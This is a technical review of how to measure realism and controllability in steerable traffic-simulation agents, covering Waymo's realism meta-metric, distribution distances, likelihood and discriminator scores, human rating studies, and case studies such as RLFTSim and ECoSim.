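Here d is a feature with weight w_d, and P_d,a(k) is the share of agent a's simulated values in bin k. The bin of the logged value at step t is k*, and V is the set of all agent-step pairs. The challenge score is the average over scenes.

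The 2025 version has ten features:

- **Kinematic:** speed, acceleration, turning rate and its rate of change.
- **Interactive:** collisions, distance to the nearest object and time to collision.
- **Map-based:** leaving the road, distance to the road edge and running a red light.

Collisions and leaving the road carry a quarter of the weight each, according to Cornelisse, and the four kinematic features together carry a fifth.

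### Why a copy of the log doesn't score 1

The program pools the time steps so that an agent doesn't have to brake at exactly the same moment as the logged driver. Montali and colleagues point out that, as a result, even a copy of the log can't reach 1. If a driver spends a quarter of the scene in each of four speed bins, an exact copy also has a quarter of its values in each bin. Every logged value then gets a probability of 0.25, so the scene's speed score is 0.25. The exception is a driver who stays in one bin, for whom a copy scores 1.

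In the 2023 challenge, a copy of the log scored 0.765 overall, with 0.999 for collisions, 0.561 for speed and 0.329 for acceleration. With the newer version, Ahmadi and colleagues got 0.829 for a log copy. Their own model, RLFTSim, scored 0.782 in the same kind of check, or 94% of the ceiling set by the log copy. A car changes speed and direction in a late cut-in, so the ceiling there is probably lower than for steady driving. A tester should work out the ceiling for the scenes being tested before calling a score poor.

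A perfect simulator would also score below the ceiling. Suppose half of all drivers in some situation stay in one speed bin and half in another. A perfect simulator splits its rollouts between the two, so it gives whatever the logged driver did a probability of 0.5. The copy gives it a probability of 1 because it reproduces the future that occurred. Part of the gap between the best models and the ceiling may therefore be impossible to close.

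In practice, the lower end of the scale isn't zero either. In a set of scenes without recorded collisions or off-road events, Cornelisse measured 0.820 for a copy of the log and 0.454 for a random policy. The rule-based traffic simulator SUMO reached 0.653 on the 2024 version, according to *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025). A difference of 0.05 therefore covers much more of the practical range than it would if scores ran from 0 to 1.

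### Who leads the challenge

Waymo isn't holding a formal challenge in 2026, but the leaderboards remain active, according to its *Challenges* page. A team can submit to the test set three times every 30 days. *TrajTok* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) won the 2025 challenge with a score of 0.7852. In the comparison by Ahmadi and colleagues, RLFTSim leads with 0.7867 and TrajTok follows with 0.7861. That comparison assumes a perfect traffic-light score for every model, so its figures can differ slightly from the official ones.

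Most of the leading models can't be steered. The steerable model by Lu and colleagues scored 0.7145 on the 2025 test server. Its 0.07-point gap to the leaders can't be attributed to steering alone, because the model also lacks the closed-loop training that many of them have. Lu and colleagues find that most of the gap comes from collisions and off-road driving, which is consistent with errors building up over eight seconds.

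Scores from different years aren't comparable. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) notes that every year Waymo adjusts the features, their weights and how the features are computed. For example, Waymo made its computation of collisions and off-road driving more accurate in December 2023, according to its *Sim Agents (v0)* page. The winner of the 2023 challenge scored 0.517 at the time, but Ahmadi and colleagues list it at 0.747 under the 2025 weights.

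### Better driving with a lower score

Cornelisse criticizes the RMM based on an experiment with two artificial drivers in 5,000 scenes. One copied the log exactly, and the other copied it with every collision and off-road event removed. The second driver scored 0.72, which would have put it 35th of 36 on the leaderboard. It lost points wherever the log contained a collision or an off-road event, even though many of those events never happened in reality.

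Trained models show the same effect. When Ahmadi and colleagues fine-tuned a model only to avoid collisions and stay on the road, collisions fell from 5.67% to 4.51% and off-road events from 15.14% to 13.95%, but the RMM stayed at 0.7769. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) describes a scene in which noise in the recording puts a human-driven car against the road boundary. A policy that kept clear of the boundary scored well below one that didn't. Chang and colleagues found that an agent that drove straight on and stayed entirely on the road got a low map score because the logged driver had turned into a car park.

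The RMM is also insensitive to how bad a collision is. Cornelisse started with 32 rollouts copied from the log. Adding one collision to each lowered the score from 0.82 to 0.57, but adding a collision at every step of a single rollout hardly changed it. The RMM therefore penalizes an agent that scrapes along another car for eight seconds no more than one that touches it for a tenth of a second.

These tests show convincingly that a better driver can score lower, but not how often the leaderboard ranks two real models in the wrong order. They also don't compare the scores with human judgments. Ahmadi and colleagues suspect that the clustering of scores near the top may partly reflect faults in the metric, even though their own model ranks first on it.

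The more basic problem for a steered agent is that the RMM compares it with the driver it replaces. If that driver stayed behind the lorry and the tester asks the agent to pull out, the agent loses points for obeying. The score is still useful for checking the same model when it is given no requests. A tester can also use it only on scenes where the logged driver did cut in late, although taking the request from the log makes a good score easier to get.

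By default, the program scores only the recording car and up to eight other road users that Waymo selected in advance, so the tester should also check that it scores the steered agent. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) supplements the RMM with comparisons of behaviour and rates of abnormal events over all moving agents.

### Jensen-Shannon distance on chosen features

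The JSD suits realism given the request better, because it compares two groups and doesn't need a logged future for each rollout. For two histograms P and Q with the average M = (P + Q)/2, it is

JSD = √( ½ · KL(P ‖ M) + ½ · KL(Q ‖ M) )

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For the perfect tailgater and all drivers, M has 37.5% short headways. The two divergences are 0.217 and 0.297, their average is 0.257, and the square root is 0.51. With logarithms to base 2, the result would be 0.61, so a report has to state the base. It should also say whether it took the square root, since some papers leave it out.

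Chance alone produces a positive JSD when there are few cases. With 20 bins, a perfect agent would typically score about 0.3 against 30 logged drivers and about 0.03 against 3,000. The tester can estimate this floor by repeatedly shuffling the labels "real" and "simulated" among the cases and recomputing the distance. If the distance with the correct labels is no higher than most of the shuffled ones, the data give no evidence of a difference. Using fewer bins lowers the floor. Treating every tenth of a second as a separate case only seems to lower it, because successive moments of one drive are nearly identical.

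An agent can also have a low JSD and still drive unlike a person. Suppose people keep short headways only in slow traffic, while an agent keeps them only at high speed. If both have the same overall shares of short headways and of high speeds, the JSDs for headway and speed are both zero. Comparing the two features jointly, or computing headways separately for slow and fast traffic, would reveal the difference, but it leaves fewer cases in each bin. Pooling many scenes causes a similar problem, because an agent that brakes on empty roads instead of at junctions may still have a normal histogram of braking. Montali and colleagues found that measures that compare whole datasets in this way were not very sensitive.

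The JSD also doesn't depend on how far apart two bins are. If two histograms don't overlap, the distance is 0.83 whether the agents drive 5 or 50 km/h too fast. The Wasserstein distance distinguishes these two cases because it measures how far the values of one histogram would have to move to match the other.

### Likelihood under a reference model

A reference model is a model trained only to imitate logged driving. It can score a steered agent by the average log-probability of the agent's actions:

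score = (1/T) · Σ_t log π_ref(a_t | s_t)

where a_t is the agent's action in situation s_t, and T is the number of steps. Chang and colleagues point out two advantages over the RMM. The score needs no logged future, so it works in situations that no recording contains, and it covers whole sequences of actions instead of separate features. It also gives a value for every agent at every step, which lets a tester find the moment when a rollout went wrong.

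The main weakness of this score is that it doesn't distinguish rare driving from absurd driving. If one driver in a thousand pulls out at a given moment, an agent that does so gets a log-probability of −6.9. A senseless swerve gets the same value if the model also assigns it a probability of one in a thousand. A low score is therefore a reason to inspect the rollout, not proof that the driving is impossible. Averaging can also hide a single bad action. Over 80 steps, one value of −6.9 lowers the average by less than 0.1, so the tester should check the lowest value as well as the average.

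A higher likelihood isn't always better, either, because an agent can raise it by always choosing the most common action. If 70% of drivers brake at some point and 30% coast, their actions have an average log-probability of −0.61 under a model that matches these frequencies. An agent that always brakes gets −0.36, so it scores better than the people it is meant to resemble. When Chang and colleagues used likelihood as a reward in training, the agents' actions became more likely but less varied. The RMM was 0.69 with rewards for reaching the goal and for likelihood. It was 0.73 when they replaced the likelihood reward with a penalty on the difference between the agent's and the reference model's action probabilities.

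The natural target for the agent's likelihood is therefore that of real drivers who did what the tester asked the agent to do. The tester uses the same reference model to score the 44 people who cut in late, then checks whether the agent's values fall in the same range. If real late mergers also get very low values at the moment they pull out, the agent's low value there is no cause for concern. The reference model should not be the one used to train the agent, since an agent trained to score well under a model will do so whatever faults the agent has.

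### A classifier that tells real from simulated

A network like the discriminator in adversarial training can also measure realism. The better it does on examples that it hasn't seen, the less realistic the simulation. In the version that Igl and colleagues describe, the network D maximises

E_sim[log D(s, a)] + E_log[log(1 − D(s, a))]

where D(s, a) is the estimated probability that action a in situation s is simulated. The best possible classifier outputs p_sim / (p_sim + p_log), the share of simulated examples among all examples that look like this one. If the two kinds of driving are identical, it outputs 0.5 everywhere and is right half the time.

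The comparison group matters as much here as for the JSD. Suppose a classifier is given one headway per driver, and the drivers are half ordinary people and half simulated tailgaters that match real tailgaters exactly. If it labels short headways "simulated", it will be right 82.5% of the time, but only because it is detecting tailgating. When the simulated tailgaters are compared with real ones instead, it can do no better than chance.

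A classifier can detect faults that nobody thought to measure, such as an odd combination of steering and braking. It can also succeed by using differences unrelated to driving. For example, logged positions contain sensor noise, while simulated ones may be perfectly smooth. The tester should smooth both in the same way and then check which features the classifier relies on.

If a classifier can't distinguish the steered agent from human drivers, that is weak evidence of realism on its own, because the classifier may be poor. With 44 real cases, it almost certainly will be. One way to check is to alter some real recordings slightly, for instance by making every lane change a third faster, and test whether the classifier can distinguish them from the unaltered ones. If it can't, its failure to detect the agent is little evidence that the agent drives like a person.

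Classifiers that judge single moments also miss a lack of variety. Igl and colleagues note that adversarial training tends to drop some of the behaviours in the data, although in theory it should match all of them. An agent that always merges in the most common human way can look real at every step, even if the simulation contains only one kind of driver. As with the reference model, the tester needs a new classifier rather than the one used to train the agent.

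### Asking people

Human judges can recognise driving that makes no sense even without a logged case to compare it with, so they are most useful for rare requests. But they are slow. Ahmadi and colleagues cite a preliminary study in which a person could take more than 40 seconds to rank a traffic simulation.

*ReactDrive* (2026), which generates driving videos, shows how to set up such a study. Each of its 34 raters received 20 randomly chosen pairs of videos, pairing ReactDrive with one of five other models. The study hid the models' names and randomised which video appeared on the left. Raters completed 623 of the 680 comparisons and answered four questions in each, including whether other road users reacted appropriately and which video they preferred overall. That leaves about 125 comparisons per rival model, which gives a margin of error of roughly nine percentage points, or more if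 raters differ in their rating habits.

The wording of the questions determines what a human rating study measures. *WorldLens* (2025) argues that numerical measures can't fully capture how people perceive realism, and asks annotators whether a video looks like a real driving recording. Its criteria for overall realism include lighting, shadows, flicker and perspective, so a visually convincing video could score well even if a car in it cuts in implausibly. To measure driving alone, a tester should show real and simulated scenes in the same simple top-down animation style, highlight one car, and ask only about how it drives.

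Judges can be shown each steered agent alongside a real driver who did the same thing in a similar scene, and asked which one is real. This is more informative than comparing two simulators, as the CtRL-Sim user study did. Judges who are right half the time can't tell the agent from the driver. About 190 comparisons give a good chance of detecting judges who are right 60% of the time, and at 40 seconds each they take a little over two hours.

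Several people should judge the same pairs, so that the tester can report how far they agree beyond chance. The usual measure is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is how often two judges agree and p_e is how often they would agree by chance. Two judges who agree on 75% of pairs, when chance alone would give 50%, have a κ of 0.5. If κ is near zero, a result of "half right" probably reflects guessing or an unclear question, and it would be wrong to credit the agent with it.

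People may also prefer traffic that is safer than real traffic. Montali and colleagues observe that people prefer simulations without collisions, yet real driving includes close calls and distracted drivers. Judges may well reject a late cut-in that a real driver performed. Pairing the agents' late cut-ins with real ones exposes this bias, because the judges will then label the real ones simulated about as often as the agents'.

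## Measuring control and realism together

An agent can do well on control and badly on realism, or the reverse, so a tester has to score both on the same rollouts. The realism score should measure how realistic the agent's behavior is given the request. Control needs several scores because no single score captures it fully.

### Scoring control

The simplest score is the success rate, the share of rollouts in which the agent did what the tester requested. It depends heavily on the definition of success. Ahmadi and colleagues use two definitions in RLFTSim, their goal-steered traffic model. A hard goal requires the agent to finish within 2 metres of a point, while a soft goal only requires it to pass within 2 metres of it. In one test, the same agents met 75% of their goals under the soft definition but only 38% under the hard one.

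A success rate also needs a baseline, because agents sometimes do what the tester wants without being steered. In that test, a model that couldn't see the goals still met 43% of them, so steering accounts for only 32 of the 75 percentage points.

If the request is a number, the tester can measure the average error between the requested and actual values. But a moderate error can still mean no control at all. Suppose the tester requests gaps of 0.5, 1 and 2 seconds, and the agent always leaves 1 second. The average error is only half a second, even though the request had no effect on the gap.

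The tester should therefore also check that the behaviour moves in the requested direction at every step of the range. Lu and colleagues report that, with all four of their controls, steered agents still did better than unsteered ones when the strength of the request rose from 1 to 5. But the effect didn't always grow. For the control meant to keep agents on the road, it fell from 0.61 to 0.42. The first figure has an error of 0.14, so the drop may be chance, but the stronger request brought no improvement.

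Steering can also change behaviour that the tester didn't ask to change. Lu and colleagues turn up one of four controls at a time, measure the returns for all four, and subtract the returns of an unsteered rollout that uses the same random numbers. The results form a four-by-four table, with the intended effects on the diagonal and the side effects everywhere else.

Even this table can mislead. Lu and colleagues' speed control rewards slower driving, and an early version of their model scored about six times as high on it as the final version because 76% of the steered agents barely moved. They therefore report the share of stalled agents and the average speed next to the control scores. The choice of measure matters too, since the 0.61 for staying on the road became −0.12 when they measured physical off-road driving instead of the return used in training. Scoring control by what the agent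 visibly does is safer than scoring it by the reward it learned from.

The last score is success on off-record requests. It belongs in a separate column from success on logged requests, because an agent can do very well on those by driving as it would have anyway.

### A sweep from mild to extreme

A single request shows how an agent does at one point. To find out where its driving breaks down, the tester has to vary the request:

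1. Fix the scenes, their starting states and the vehicle under test, and leave out scenes that the agent trained on.
2. Choose a series of requests from mild to extreme, starting with no request at all. For a late cut-in, these might be gaps of three, two, one and half a second.
3. Decide on the worst realism that the test will accept.
4. Run every setting, meaning a model at a given control strength, on every request, with the same random numbers for each setting.
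5. Score control and realism given the request at each step.
6. Repeat with new random numbers and, if the budget allows, with retrained copies of the model.
7. For each request, plot one point per setting, with control on one axis and realism on the other.

The frontier consists of the settings for which no other tested setting gives both more control and more realism. Here are invented results for a gap of one second, where the tester has decided to reject any JSD above 0.20:

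| Control strength | Success (%) | JSD from human late mergers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35 | 0.15 | On the frontier |
| 1 | 60 | 0.17 | On the frontier |
| 2 | 80 | 0.24 | On the frontier, but rejected |
| 4 | 76 | 0.38 | Worse than strength 2 on both scores |

The tester would use strength 1. At a gap of half a second, every strength might exceed the limit. The tester would then know how late a cut-in this agent can simulate, which is often more useful than an average over all requests.

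Testers have to set the limit before they see the results, because afterwards they can always choose one that their preferred model just meets. A sensible limit lies between the distance obtained with shuffled labels and the distance between slightly altered human recordings and the originals.

Repeated runs matter because random variation can hide the differences between settings. *sumoITScontrol* (2026) describes tests of a controller that meters traffic onto a motorway, with 20 random seeds for each setting. The differences between settings were so small compared with the spread between runs that a single run of each could have ranked them differently. Steered agents have the same problem. In an older version of the model by Lu and colleagues, the safety control had an effect of 0.21 with an error of 0.22, so it may have had no real effect.

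The sweep is also worth running with more than one driving system as the vehicle under test. In *ReactSim-Bench* (2026), CATK, a fine-tuned traffic model, was more realistic than its base model but reacted slightly worse when the automated vehicle departed from its log. A steered agent could likewise behave realistically around one vehicle but fail to respond to another.

### How RLFTSim learns to reach goals

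RLFTSim (May 2026) is a good test case because it reports control and realism for several versions of one model. Ahmadi and colleagues start with SMART, an imitation model that builds each agent's path from half-second pieces of motion. They then fine-tune it by reinforcement learning, first for realism alone and then for goals.

The realism reward comes from the RMM, which gives one score to a whole set of rollouts and so doesn't show which of them helped. Ahmadi and colleagues get around this by leaving out one rollout at a time. With N rollouts, number i receives

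r_i = (1/N) Σ_j RMM_−j − RMM_−i

where RMM_−i is the score of the set without rollout i. Suppose that leaving out each of four rollouts in turn gives scores of 0.78, 0.78, 0.78 and 0.74. The average is 0.77, so the first three rollouts each receive −0.01 and the last, whose absence hurt the most, receives 0.03. The variance of this reward falls with the square of the number of rollouts, which makes training more stable than scoring each rollout by itself. A penalty keeps the model close to the original. This stage raised the RMM on the validation scenes from 0.7804 to 0.7830.

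For the second stage, the researchers tried two ways of feeding in the goal. Concatenation adds the goal's coordinates to the agent's own features. Indication adds a yes-or-no flag to the features that describe how each agent relates to each nearby piece of road, marking the piece closest to the goal. The flag is probably easier to learn, since it has only two values, and an agent without a flag drives without a goal. But the flag gives the goal's position less precisely than coordinates do.

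Each input method comes in a version trained on hard goals and a version trained on soft ones. The reward for a rollout is

R_i = (1 − λ) · r_i + λ · g_i

where g_i is the share of scored agents that met their goal. The published results use λ = 0.1. This doesn't mean that realism has nine times the influence of goals, because the two terms have different scales. In the example above, the best rollout leads the others by 0.04 in realism, which becomes 0.036 after weighting. If one more agent out of nine meets its goal, that adds 0.011.

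Agents rarely reach difficult goals early in training, so they would get little reward to learn from. To address this, the program creates hindsight goals. It generates several rollouts from the same start, picks the one with the highest RMM, and uses the places where its agents ended up as new goals. These goals are reachable because the model has just reached them. When training on them, the program adjusts for how likely the same actions are under the new goal compared with the old one. Hindsight goals probably help less with unusual manoeuvres, since they come from places the model's agents already reach.

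### What the goals cost

Ahmadi and colleagues tested all versions on the full set of validation scenes, with each agent's last recorded position as its goal. The kinematic score covers speed, acceleration and turning:

| Version | Missed goals (%) | RMM | Kinematic score | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-free | 16.6 | 0.7830 | 0.4924 | Yes |
| Indicated, hard | 13.4 | 0.7827 | 0.4916 | Yes |
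| Indicated, soft | 9.2 | 0.7819 | 0.4887 | Yes |
| Concatenated, soft | 10.5 | 0.7776 | 0.4794 | No |
| Concatenated, hard | 15.0 | 0.7774 | 0.4791 | No |

A miss here means the agent never passed its goal. The indicated soft version beats both concatenated versions on both scores, so neither concatenated version is on the frontier. Their realism scores are also below the base model's 0.7804, so learning goals this way reduced realism by more than the first stage had raised it.

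Each RMM in the table has a standard error of about 0.0003, so the difference between two versions has a standard error of about 0.0005. The goal-free and indicated hard versions differ by 0.0003, which could easily be due to chance. The indicated soft version scores 0.0011 lower than the goal-free one, a difference of 2.4 standard errors, so the loss is probably real but very small. It scores 0.0043 higher than the concatenated soft version, a difference of more than nine standard errors.

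All the versions drove the same scenes, but these figures treat them as if each had driven different ones. A paired comparison would be more sensitive. Ahmadi and colleagues run paired tests on their reward functions but report none for the goal versions. The standard errors also don't measure how much the scores would change if someone trained the same version again.

About two-thirds of the indicated soft version's loss comes from the kinematic score, although that score makes up only a fifth of the RMM. The kinematic score drops by 0.0037, about five standard errors. The agents seem to change their pace to reach their goals, as other goal-steered agents do, but this barely shows in the overall score.

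Five points are also too few to trace a frontier. The researchers tried λ values of both 0.1 and 0.5 and note that higher values give stronger steering, but they report the trade-off only for 0.1. Results for several values would show whether the loss stays small as control increases or starts to rise steeply.

### Manoeuvres that the driver didn't make

All those goals came from the log, and even the goal-free model, which couldn't see them, passed 83.4%. To test off-record requests, Ahmadi and colleagues collected 100 scenes in which the recording car could have made several different manoeuvres. They picked goals by hand for driving straight on, turning left or right, making a U-turn and changing lanes. With only the manoeuvres that the car had not made, the results were:

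| Version | Passes the goal (%) | Finishes at the goal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no goal input | 42.9 | 35.4 |
| Concatenated, soft | 75.3 | 37.6 |
| Concatenated, hard | 68.4 | 50.0 |
| Indicated, soft | 64.5 | 38.8 |
| Indicated, hard | 50.7 | 44.2 |

The order is now reversed, and the concatenated versions, which a tester would have discarded after the first test, pass the most goals. One possible reason is that coordinates still specify the exact destination even when the goal is somewhere unexpected.

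With 100 scenes, some of this could be chance. If each scene counts as one independent trial, the gap between the two soft versions is 1.7 standard errors and the gap between the two hard ones is 2.6. But the reversal is probably real, because both gaps are in the same direction and the concatenated hard version also did better than the indicated hard one when the researchers changed the time of the goal. They set the goal up to three seconds before the end of the scene, using the car's logged position, or up to three seconds after it, by extending the car's path.

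This second test is close to the sweep described above, since it goes from the logged goal to increasingly distant ones. However, neither off-record test includes a realism score, so we can't tell from the published figures whether the concatenated soft version makes its U-turns as people do or swings across three lanes to pass within 2 metres of the point.

The usual explanation for such a gap is that there is no correct answer to measure against. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) points out that each episode of real driving has only one recorded outcome, so nobody knows what would have happened after a different action. Its benchmark uses the CARLA simulator, which can rerun the same situation with a different action. This gives a correct answer for the simulated world, but doesn't show what human drivers would do, because the simulated cars follow scripts.

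A realism score doesn't need the missing outcome, though, because it can use people who made U-turns elsewhere for comparison. *CCFM* (2026), which generates collision scenes, has a realism score that needs no recording of the requested crash. The score combines how often cars leave the road with how far their acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, differ from real driving. But it covers only the cars that react to the attacker. The attacker, which is the steered car, gets a separate off-road rate, so the score gives little evidence of whether that car drives like a person.

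### Requests that give away the answer

Logged goals also make a steered agent look more realistic than it is. *ECoSim*, published in July 2026, shows how large this effect can be. It freezes a trained traffic model and adds small adapters that rescale and shift the model's internal features, much as Control-ITRA does for target speed. The adapters initially change nothing, so training starts from the unsteered model's driving. They need only 1% of the available training scenes that come with a control signal.

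A tester can steer the agents with a sketch, which is a series of future waypoints, with a learned behaviour vector, or with text. In the main test, all three requests came from the recording of the same scene. The results with a version of SMART were:

| Request | Distance from the log, best rollout (m) | RMM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.50 | 0.7728 |
| Text | 1.35 | 0.7767 |
| Behaviour vector | 0.32 | 0.7912 |
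| Sketch | 0.26 | 0.7984 |

A model gets a higher RMM score when it gives a high probability to the recorded future. Each request contains part of that future, so requests that reveal more of it raise the score more. A sketch gives the car's position at several moments, so the model no longer has to spread its rollouts over the other things a driver might have done. An unsteered model without this information could represent human driving just as well and still score lower, so the steered model's higher score doesn't establish the paper's claim that control also improves realism.

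Another comparison in the same paper supports this reading. In the main test, every agent with a recorded future received a sketch, including agents that the RMM doesn't score. When only the scored agents received one, the RMM fell from 0.7984 to 0.7898, so about a third of the gain came from revealing what the other road users would do. With text, the RMM was nearly the same whether all agents received it (0.7767) or only the scored ones did (0.7770), presumably because a phrase such as "turn left at the intersection" reveals much less than a sketch.

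The realism RLFTSim loses to control could therefore be larger than the 0.0011 in the table. Its goals reveal where each car ended up, which should raise the RMM, yet the score fell slightly. If the logged goals helped RLFTSim only as much as text helped ECoSim, the loss from control would be about 0.005, which is still small but more than four times the published figure. This estimate is only a rough guide, because the two studies use different base models and may use different versions of the metric.

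A tester can remove most of this advantage by using the same goal information to filter the unsteered model's rollouts. The tester runs the unsteered model many times in each scene and keeps 32 rollouts in which the agent happens to pass the logged goal. Steering has not distorted these rollouts, so if the steered agent scores lower than they do, the difference is a fairer estimate of how much steering reduces realism. The method works for one agent and a fairly common goal, but if the goal is rare, too few rollouts will pass it.

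### What ECoSim's agents do with borrowed requests

The ECoSim researchers also tested off-record requests. They took 250 agents and looked for drivers in similar surroundings who had done something else, such as turning, changing lanes or stopping. They then gave each agent up to four of these drivers' requests:

| Request | Same manoeuvre as the other driver (%) | Collisions (%) | Driving score (0–100) |
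|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.6 | 78.4 |
| Text | 69.8 | 5.2 | 79.6 |
| Behaviour vector | 73.9 | 7.7 | 80.3 |
| Sketch | 70.6 | 8.4 | 79.3 |

They reasonably leave out the RMM here, because it would penalise agents for departing from the log. They conclude that the agents keep their safety and driving quality. The collision rates don't support this for sketches, which raised collisions by roughly half, or for behaviour vectors, which raised them by more than a third. In a separate comparison on other scenes, both raised the collision rate by about half, from 7.2% to around 11%, while text left it unchanged.

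The driving score rose anyway because of what it measures. It combines progress, comfort, lane keeping and a few other terms, and it counts only collisions that are the agent's fault. For steered agents, it measures progress along the requested path, so it partly rewards following the request. It also doesn't compare the agent's driving with human driving. A tester can use the score to look for gross faults, but not to measure realism on a frontier plot.

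Results were worse for rare requests. The researchers picked eight unusual behaviours, such as tight merges and aggressive U-turns, from the scenes that were hardest for their traffic model to predict, and transferred them to new scenes. The steered agents collided in 15.7% of cases when the new surroundings matched the old ones, and in 31.8% when the researchers chose the agents at random. The researchers attribute many of these crashes to a trade-off between carrying out the behaviour and interacting safely. In some failures, an agent braked on request with a car close behind it, or forced its way into dense traffic.

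Rare human manoeuvres may also be riskier, so some of the extra collisions could be realistic. Some of the data needed to check this already exist, because every borrowed request came from a driver who actually made the manoeuvre. The tester could compare the steered agents' gaps, braking and speed with those of other drivers who made the same kind of merge. The driver who supplied the sketch is a poor choice for this comparison because the agent is copying that driver's path.

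### Does control have to cost realism?

Ahmadi and colleagues say their goal-steered agents reach their goals without compromising realism, while Rahmani and colleagues describe a central tension between controllability and realism. They disagree partly because they mean different kinds of realism.

For overall realism, a cost is unavoidable. Suppose that a share p of drivers do something and a steered agent does it in a share s of its rollouts. However good the agent is, its driving must differ from the log by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at least

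s · ln(s/p) + (1 − s) · ln((1 − s)/(1 − p))

If half of all drivers turn left and the agent always does, the minimum is 0.69, and no training method can get below it. If one driver in a thousand cuts in late, the minimum is 2.8 for an agent that cuts in late half the time and 6.9 for one that always does.

Realism given the request has no such minimum. The agent reaches the lower bound when its late cut-ins match those of real late mergers and the rest of its driving matches that of everyone else. Such an agent has full control and drives exactly like people who do what was requested. Control and realism therefore don't have to conflict if enough people have done what the tester asks. If nobody has, there is no human driving to match, so the loss of realism can't be clearly measured.

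Real models fall short of this ideal, and an early experiment shows how a trade-off can come from the training method. Koeberle, Sabatini and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the trade off between human driving imitation and safety*, trained agents to drive through a German roundabout. The agents weren't steerable, but the two aims in training pulled in different directions, much as a request and realism can. GAIL learns to imitate people by fooling a discriminator. PPO learns from a reward for moving forward and a penalty for collisions. MOPPO, the researchers' own method, uses both signals and adjusts the training steps when the two conflict. "Mixed" agents trained with both replayed cars and rule-based ones that react:

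| Agent | Distance from the log over 15 s (m) | Collisions, replayed traffic (%) | Collisions, reactive traffic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 4.66 | 40 | 78 |
| PPO | 8.13 | 17 | 40 |
| PPO, mixed | 6.38 | 17 | 21 |
| MOPPO, mixed | 4.65 | 10 | 32 |

GAIL stayed closer to the log and PPO crashed less, which is the trade-off in the paper's title. But mixed MOPPO stayed as close to the log as GAIL and crashed less than PPO in replayed traffic. The conflict between GAIL and PPO therefore came from how they were trained. That makes sense, since the human drivers in the log drove safely.

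The improvement didn't carry over completely to reactive traffic, where mixed MOPPO collided in 32% of episodes and mixed PPO in 21%, so the agent that imitated people less well was again safer. The evidence is also limited because the agents controlled only their speed along a fixed path, there were just 128 test scenes, and distance from the log is a weak measure of realism. Still, Koeberle and colleagues show that two methods can appear to lie on a frontier simply because nobody has tried a better one.

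The same seems to hold for mild control requests. RLFTSim's indicated goals reduced realism very little on its own test, and CtRL-Sim's agents even became slightly more realistic when tilted towards somewhat better driving. Realism suffers more when requests are more extreme. When Lu and colleagues raised the strength of their speed control from 1 to 5, the increase in stalled agents grew from 2.1 to 4.6 percentage points, and the agents' average speed fell from 95% to 89% of the recorded speed. ECoSim's results for rare manoeuvres and CtRL-Sim's for strong tilts fit this pattern. Most plausibly, control reduces realism little where the data is dense and more as requests get rarer, but no study here measures this growing loss by comparing the agents with people who did the same thing.

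Existing work already provides the parts for such a study. RLFTSim's shifted goals provide seven steps, from three seconds before the logged endpoint to three seconds beyond it, and ECoSim's search can find drivers in similar surroundings who covered the distance each step requires. Running RLFTSim's four goal versions at each step would give 28 points, each with a success rate and a measure of how much the simulated driving differs from that of those drivers. If the concatenated versions drove as naturally as the indicated ones at the largest shifts, they would belong on the frontier there despite their poor scores on logged goals.

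## Giving each control one recognisable effect

A tester can sweep a request from mild to extreme only if they know what each control does. Target speeds and waypoints have an obvious meaning, but the 16 numbers of a TrafficBots personality don't. A tester who changes one of them to get a later cut-in may also get a faster car, and then can't tell whether the gap or the speed caused a crash. A better design would have one number for following distance and another for speed, each with a known scale, such as half a second of headway per unit.

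Researchers call a learned space with this property disentangled. The term has no single accepted definition, according to *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018). The usual idea is that data vary in a few underlying ways, called factors, and changing one factor changes only one coordinate of the learned space. A tester also needs each coordinate to change only one aspect of the agent's driving.

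### Codes that a second network can recognise

A policy trained only to fool a discriminator can ignore an extra input. Li, Song and Ermon (2017), in *InfoGAIL*, give it a reason not to. Before each rollout, the program draws a code c at random and gives it to the policy. A second network, Q, then tries to guess the code from the resulting driving τ. The policy earns reward for driving like the recorded humans and for making the code easy to guess. The second reward is

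L_I = E[log Q(c | τ)] + H(c) ≤ I(c; τ)

where H(c) is the uncertainty about the code before the drive, and I(c; τ) is the mutual information, which measures how much the drive reveals about the code. With two equally likely codes and logarithms to base 2, L_I is 1 if Q is always certain and right, and 0 if Q can only guess.

Li and colleagues tested this in a racing simulator with recordings of people overtaking on the left or on the right. Without labels, the two codes came to represent the two sides. Q assigned 81.9% of the recorded moments to the correct side, compared with 55.4% for a standard clustering method and 90.8% for a network trained with labels. The program draws the code before the drive begins, so the code also can't carry information about later outside events, which is the leak that Igl and colleagues warn about.

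However, this reward only makes the codes recognisable. It worked well here because the drives differed in one obvious way and the researchers provided exactly two codes. In ordinary traffic, the codes could separate drivers by speed, lane position or any mixture of traits that Q can detect.

Kuefler and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Burn-In Demonstrations for Multi-Modal Imitation Learning*, tried a harder case. Their method, Burn-InfoGAIL, infers the code from five seconds of a driver's recorded behaviour, and the policy then continues in the same style. The drivers were rule-based cars on an oval track, with four styles:

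| | Short headway | Long headway |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | Aggressive | Speeder |
| **Slow** | Tailgater | Passive |

The researchers scored how well the inferred codes matched the true styles, with 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match. Burn-InfoGAIL scored 0.38, InfoGAIL 0.16 and a classifier trained with labels 0.95. Without a term that rewards using all the codes, Burn-InfoGAIL gave every driver the same code, so Q predicted the code perfectly but the score was 0.

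Speed and headway varied separately in the data, but the learned codes differed mostly along a single scale, from aggressive to passive, that combined the two. Traffic may be part of the reason, since aggressive cars and tailgaters both ended up queuing behind passive ones, where they would look much alike. A tester also cannot change speed and headway separately using a single code with four values. Two codes with two values each would allow this, but nothing in the reward would make one control speed and the other headway.

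### Why a stronger penalty isn't enough

Another approach is to raise the weight β on the KL term that Zhang and colleagues use to train personalities. Each coordinate then has to improve the reconstruction by more than it adds to the penalty, which is meant to encourage the model to use one coordinate for each factor. Related methods penalise total correlation, which is zero when the coordinates are statistically independent.

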